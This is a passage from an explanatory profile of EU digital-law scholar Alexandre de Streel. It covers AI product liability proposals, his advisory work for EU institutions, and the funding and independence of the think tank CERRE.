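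Liability rules are harder to design when preventing an accident requires care from several firms. A self-driving car, for instance, needs both reliable sensors and working software. Buiten and colleagues give the example of an accident that would cost €1 million and has a 5% chance of happening if either firm is careless, but 3% if both are careful. Care by both firms therefore reduces the expected cost of accidents by €20,000.

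Suppose taking care costs the sensor maker €12,000 and the software maker €3,000. If they split the damages equally, each gains only €10,000 from taking care, so the sensor maker doesn't do it. The paper proposes charging each careless firm €400,000 after an accident, which gives both the full €20,000 incentive. It acknowledges that courts will rarely know the probabilities needed to calculate this charge.

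### What the authors recommended

Buiten and colleagues wanted producers to bear more of the responsibility as AI systems become more autonomous, because users then have less control. They recommended four changes to the 1985 directive:

- It should clearly cover software. Some countries treated a program on a disc as a product but were unsure about the same program as a download.
- The definition of a defect should take account of updates and of systems that keep learning after sale.
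- Courts should judge an autonomous system by the failure rate of all the units that use the same algorithm. A self-driving car may miss a white truck that any human would see and still have fewer accidents than human drivers.
- Victims should face a lower standard of proof, possibly with a right to evidence from the producer. The authors thought that reversing the burden of proof would shift too much risk to producers.

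The proposal on failure rates fits their economic approach but could be hard on victims. Someone injured by the car would get nothing from the producer if the fleet as a whole was safe enough, even though everyone else benefits from the technology.

Buiten and colleagues also wanted operators, the owners and users of AI systems, to remain liable, because they decide when to use a system and how closely to supervise it. In October 2020 the Parliament had called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of listed high-risk systems. Buiten and colleagues preferred to limit strict liability to particular sectors or uses. They argued that a general list would be hard to define and keep up to date, and that existing sector rules already cover most dangerous uses, such as vehicles and medical devices. Their case depends on those sector rules being good enough.

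Google and Vodafone supported the CERRE report, and the consumer organisation BEUC and three Commission departments took part in discussions about it. Its recommendation to cover software would expose technology companies to more claims, but its recommendations to limit strict liability and keep the burden of proof on victims would protect them.

### Liability law since 2022

The EU replaced the 1985 directive with a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old ones still cover earlier products. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a producer can be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update.

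Courts can also order producers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the victim has shown that it is likely. These rules largely match what Buiten and colleagues recommended, though a Commission expert group had already called for software to count as a product in 2019. The directive does not adopt Buiten and colleagues' failure-rate test, and still defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect.

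For claims based on fault, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a party's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In *AI liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2024) examined how this proposal and the new product rules could together complement the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against operators therefore still depend mostly on national law.

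The refused borrower would gain little from the new product liability rules, because they do not cover purely financial loss. She would have to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or national fault liability, and she may need an explanation of the decision before she can use any of them.

De Streel's more recent work for CERRE has mostly been about platforms and the design of digital regulation. In January 2026, CERRE's list of his papers included only two on AI, the ones from 2020 and 2021. But the list's latest entry was from January 2025, and the list does not cover work he published elsewhere.

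## Advising EU institutions and leading research at CERRE

De Streel wrote most of his CERRE reports while the EU was preparing the DMA and the DSA. CERRE's profile of him lists sixteen reports, eleven of them dated between February 2020 and May 2021. CERRE published recommendations for the DMA on 24 November 2020 and for the DSA on 2 December, and the Commission proposed both laws on 15 December. During those sixteen months, he also wrote two studies for the Parliament, co-wrote the New Competition Tool study for the Commission and joined one of the Commission's expert groups.

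Who pays for his advice, and how much control he has over its content, depends on the form it takes:

| Form of advice | Who chooses him | Who pays | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission expert group | The Commission, after a competitive selection | The Commission, normally for travel costs only | The experts, within tasks the Commission sets |
| Commissioned study | The institution that orders it | That institution | The authors, in answer to the institution's questions |
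| Advisory board of a study | Probably the firm that carries out the study | The institution pays the firm | The study's authors |
| CERRE report | CERRE's leadership | CERRE's members and project sponsors | The project leader, the academic directors and the director general |
| Press comment | A journalist or editor | Normally nobody | De Streel chooses his words, and the journalist chooses which to use |

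### The Commission's platform expert group

The EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy studies how platforms such as marketplaces and search engines treat the businesses that depend on them. It consists of Commission officials and fifteen outside experts, and a contractor gathers data for them.

Bruno Liebhaberg, CERRE's director general, chaired the first group of experts (CERRE, 2018). He said that his fellow experts and the Commission had appointed him, so the members probably had a say in the choice. The group's final reports came out in February 2021.

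The European Commission then selected fifteen experts for a second term, including de Streel. CERRE's *Alexandre de Streel on expert group to the EU Observatory* (2021) announced his appointment on 26 March 2021, as Liebhaberg's term was ending. It described him only as a member, so he may have become chair later. Two people from CERRE's leadership chaired the group in succession. The Commission's public list of members gave de Streel's CERRE post next to his Namur professorship.

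The Commission asked the experts to follow trends, analyse potentially harmful practices and help prepare its annual work programme on these issues. Such practices include a platform favouring its own products and a contract term that stops a business, such as a hotel, from offering a lower price on its own website. The DMA deals with both, but the Commission had proposed it before the second group started.

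The group's plan for 2021–2022 had eight workstreams:

1. Online advertising
2. The infrastructural power of platforms
3. A series of workshops on innovation
4. Platform governance
5. Algorithmic discrimination
6. The use of platform technologies, such as big data and AI, in autocratic countries
7. Oversight and enforcement
8. A contribution to the evaluation of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a 2019 law that requires platforms to explain their rankings to the businesses that use them

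The Commission published the plan, the meeting minutes and the status of each workstream. Its description of the Observatory mentions final reports only for the first group and gives no end date for the second. CERRE's latest biography of de Streel describes him as having been the group's chair, so his term has probably ended.

### Studies for the Parliament and the OECD

The Parliament pays outside experts to write studies that its committees request. The studies carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. In 2020 de Streel co-wrote two of them for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, which was preparing its position on the future DSA.

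He wrote *The e-commerce Directive as the cornerstone of the Internal Market* (2020) with the lawyer Martin Husovec. The directive, from 2000, includes three core principles. An online service mainly has to follow the law of the EU country where it is established. A service that stores users' material is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require such services to monitor everything their users post.

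If a trader offers a fake designer handbag on a marketplace, the marketplace is not liable while it is unaware of the listing, but it may be if it leaves the listing up after the brand's owner reports it. The directive did not set out how the owner should report the bag or how the trader could object. De Streel and Husovec recommended keeping the three principles, adding common EU duties for handling illegal content, and strengthening enforcement.

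De Streel wrote the other study, *Online Platforms' Moderation of Illegal Content Online* (2020), with CRIDS colleagues including Hervé Jacquemin and Michèle Ledger. They found that EU law had developed in layers, with the 2000 directive covering all illegal content and stricter rules applying to video-sharing platforms and to four kinds of material: terrorist content, child sexual abuse, racist and xenophobic hate speech, and copyright infringement.

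They recommended stronger basic duties for all platforms, such as offering simple ways to report content and contest its removal, and stricter duties where the content or the platform created greater risks. The DSA also combines basic and stricter duties, but its strictest duties depend on a service's number of users, not on the kind of illegal content.

De Streel has also written for the OECD, where competition authorities from mostly wealthy countries compare their methods. In *Disruptive Innovation and Competition Policy Enforcement* (2015), he and Pierre Larouche distinguished sustaining from disruptive innovation. Sustaining innovation improves what existing customers already value, such as the sharpness of photographic film. Disruptive innovation comes from outside the established industry and offers something different. Early digital cameras, for example, took worse pictures but needed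 no film.

Competition authorities usually start from existing products and the firms that sell them. For example, an authority that looked only at photographic film would not have seen a camera maker as a competitor. De Streel and Larouche wanted authorities to watch for established firms that use their power to block or buy such outsiders. De Streel returned to the subject in a March 2020 CERRE report on acquisitions by large technology companies.

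*The Regulation of Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), which he wrote for the OECD with the economist Marc Bourreau, deals with sellers that use personal data to estimate what each customer would pay. Instead of charging two customers €80 each, a seller might charge €60 to the one who would not pay more and €100 to the one who would. The first customer can then buy the product, but the second pays more. De Streel and Bourreau concluded that the practice could help or harm consumers overall, and that several EU laws already limited it without banning it.

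### Roles at CERRE and how its projects work

De Streel seems to have started at CERRE as a research fellow, the title it gives most of its outside academics. The earliest of his reports that CERRE lists, on internet platforms and non-discrimination, dates from December 2017. He was academic co-director by March 2021 and academic director by January 2026, but CERRE does not give the date of either promotion. CERRE's *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* lists three academic co-directors: Bourreau, the information systems scholar Jan Krämer, and Sally Broughton Micova, who works on media and platform policy.

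As academic director, de Streel shares responsibility with the co-directors for the scientific quality of CERRE's work, including reports he did not write. Between April and July 2026, CERRE listed nine publications on EU digital law, on subjects including high-risk AI systems, data protection and the governance of the DMA.

CERRE's *FAQs* say that its members "play a central role" in shaping its work programme, along with the academic team. Its policy on independence describes a more modest role, in which CERRE consults members but its academic leadership and director general decide. The two descriptions are compatible, because members can influence which questions CERRE studies without making the final decision.

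Each project's sponsors sit on its steering committee and can comment on the draft before publication. The researchers must consider every comment but are free to reject it. All communication with sponsors goes through CERRE's staff. A senior academic reviews the method, analysis and recommendations. CERRE names the sponsors in the published report.

CERRE has required its researchers to declare conflicts of interest since 1 October 2021, and reports include the declarations when necessary. Most of de Streel's reports on the DMA and the DSA, and both of his AI reports, were published before then, though the one on AI liability did name its sponsors.

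Membership fees brought in 46% of CERRE's revenue in 2024, and contributions to research projects brought in the rest. In 2021, according to CERRE, about 40% came from fees and 60% from projects. CERRE received €25,000 that year from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

CERRE's members include Booking.com, a travel platform that the Commission designated as a gatekeeper in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Vodafone and the British regulator Ofcom have also supported or contributed to CERRE's work.

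### Technology companies' money

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised CERRE by name. With two partner organisations, it examined registrations for the Commission's March 2024 workshops, where gatekeepers answered questions about their compliance with the DMA. The Commission had asked participants to declare any affiliation with a gatekeeper. One in five had a link to one, and most of them did not declare it.

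Nine think tanks registered people for the workshops, eight of them with funding from large technology companies, and none of their participants declared a link. CERRE accounted for seven registrations and received money from all six companies that were then gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that anyone from CERRE defended a gatekeeper at the workshops, and it does not accuse de Streel of anything. It recommended that the Commission ask more precise questions in future, so participants may have been unsure whether "affiliation" included funding. But CERRE names its sponsors in its reports, and its participants could easily have named them when they registered.

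The investigative outlet Follow the Money raised a broader criticism in October 2025. Its journalists found that about a third of the funding of Brussels' most influential think tanks came from American sources. The Good Lobby (2025), a group that promotes transparent lobbying, estimates the American funding at €115 million or more, out of a total of about €350 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta alone gave more than €7 million in 2023.

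Neither The Good Lobby's account nor Follow the Money's own summary, *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking*, names CERRE. CERRE may still have been among the roughly fifty think tanks the journalists examined.

The total is a poor guide to a think tank like CERRE. Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning office, attributes much of it to large American organisations that are active in Brussels or have close relations with it. He examined 21 Brussels think tanks with annual budgets above €500,000, including CERRE, and found at least €4 million a year in funding from American sources. Google was the largest private donor, at around €1 million.

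Blum counted 29 funders of three types for CERRE and ranked it eighth for funding diversity. Bruegel came first, with 60 funders of five types. His score combines the number of funders with the number of types but does not measure how much each funder gives, so a think tank that gets most of its money from two of its 29 funders would score the same as one funded equally by all 29. Blum also lists CERRE among four think tanks working on digital issues that received sums in the tens of thousands of euros from Chinese-linked companies such as Huawei and Shein, but he does not specify which company paid which think tank.

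He is concerned that funding can influence which subjects think tanks study and how they approach them, though he does not question the independence of individual researchers. Funders may also get better access to researchers. CERRE, for example, scheduled a members-only breakfast in September 2026 on how to improve the Digital Networks Act, the Commission's proposal for new telecoms rules.

CERRE responds that its members have conflicting interests and that regulators have the same rights as companies, so no single member can control the result. Salsabil Fayed, one of the Follow the Money journalists, also said in The Europeans' *What do the Epstein files reveal about Europe’s elite?* that varied funding is the best protection. But variety helps most when the funders disagree, as Google and DuckDuckGo do about rules for search engines. The largest platforms, however, may all want lighter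 duties for gatekeepers.

CERRE's other safeguards let readers see who supported a report and give its authors the right to refuse changes. They do not show whether a sponsor's comments softened a draft, because CERRE's policy does not require it to publish the comments or the authors' replies. Peer review can find weak reasoning, but it cannot correct for subjects CERRE never chose to study. The 2021 policy also required the reviewer to come from "the CERRE community", which the current policy no longer mentions.

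As academic director, de Streel can take part in the final decision on a report's content, even when he wrote the report. One of the co-directors could replace him in those cases, but the policy does not require it.

A better test would compare his CERRE reports with his publicly funded work on the same subject. He wrote about the DSA for both the Parliament and CERRE in 2020. If the CERRE report proposed clearly lighter obligations for platforms, that would be some evidence that sponsors influenced it. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence of independence, because he had already taken a public position in the Parliament studies.

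### Simplifying EU digital law

By 2025 most of the EU's new digital laws were in place, and debate had moved to whether there were too many and whether they worked well together. On 22 January 2025 CERRE published *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, the most recent report on its list of de Streel's work. The report covers how the EU prepares and evaluates its digital laws.

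The 2026 amendments to the AI Act came from the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify the rules on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The Commission expected the package to save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs if the EU adopted it by early 2027. The Parliament's internal market committee requested a study of the package from Visionary Analytics, a research firm. De Streel and Roxana Radu of the University of Oxford formed the study's advisory board. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) present the opinions in the study, *A Digital Omnibus*, as theirs alone, so its conclusions are not necessarily de Streel's.

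They found that some of the proposals would change people's rights while others would remove duplication. For example, a company could use a single portal to report cyberattacks under several laws, though the laws would still differ on which incidents it has to report. The Commission also proposed repealing the Platform-to-Business Regulation because it overlaps with the DSA and the DMA. De Streel's expert group had helped to evaluate that regulation.

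The most disputed changes concern the GDPR. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and gives the file to a software company. Under the proposal, the file would remain personal data for the hospital, which can match the codes to names, but might not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to do so. The Commission says this clarifies existing case law. Critics fear that how well the same information is protected would depend on who holds it.

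Another change would let organisations refuse a person's request for their own data, or charge for it, if the person wanted it for reasons unrelated to data protection. For example, an employee in a dispute with her employer might want her data as evidence. The employer would then have to judge her motives, and would have an interest in judging them unfavourably.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė advised the Parliament to treat the two groups of proposals differently and to require evidence for each major change, including evidence of who would save money. They wanted it to reopen laws only where guidance and standard forms would not be enough. They also recommended adding enforceable safeguards, considering the geopolitical effects, and checking whether authorities had the staff and money to apply the new rules.

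The package would also change the rules behind cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. People could set their preferences once, for instance in a browser, which would pass them on to each site. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė thought this could lead to fewer banners, but warned that much would depend on how browsers and platforms designed the settings. A proposed exemption for media companies could also distort competition.

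CERRE's news listings give the subjects of de Streel's recent press comments, but not his positions. On 26 January 2026 he discussed cookie-banner reform on *Truth on the Market*, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank. The next day he commented on the DSA for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, and in February he commented on the EU's investigation of the online retailer Shein for *Le Monde*. In August, *POLITICO* quoted him on the EU's changing approach to enforcing its rules against large technology companies.
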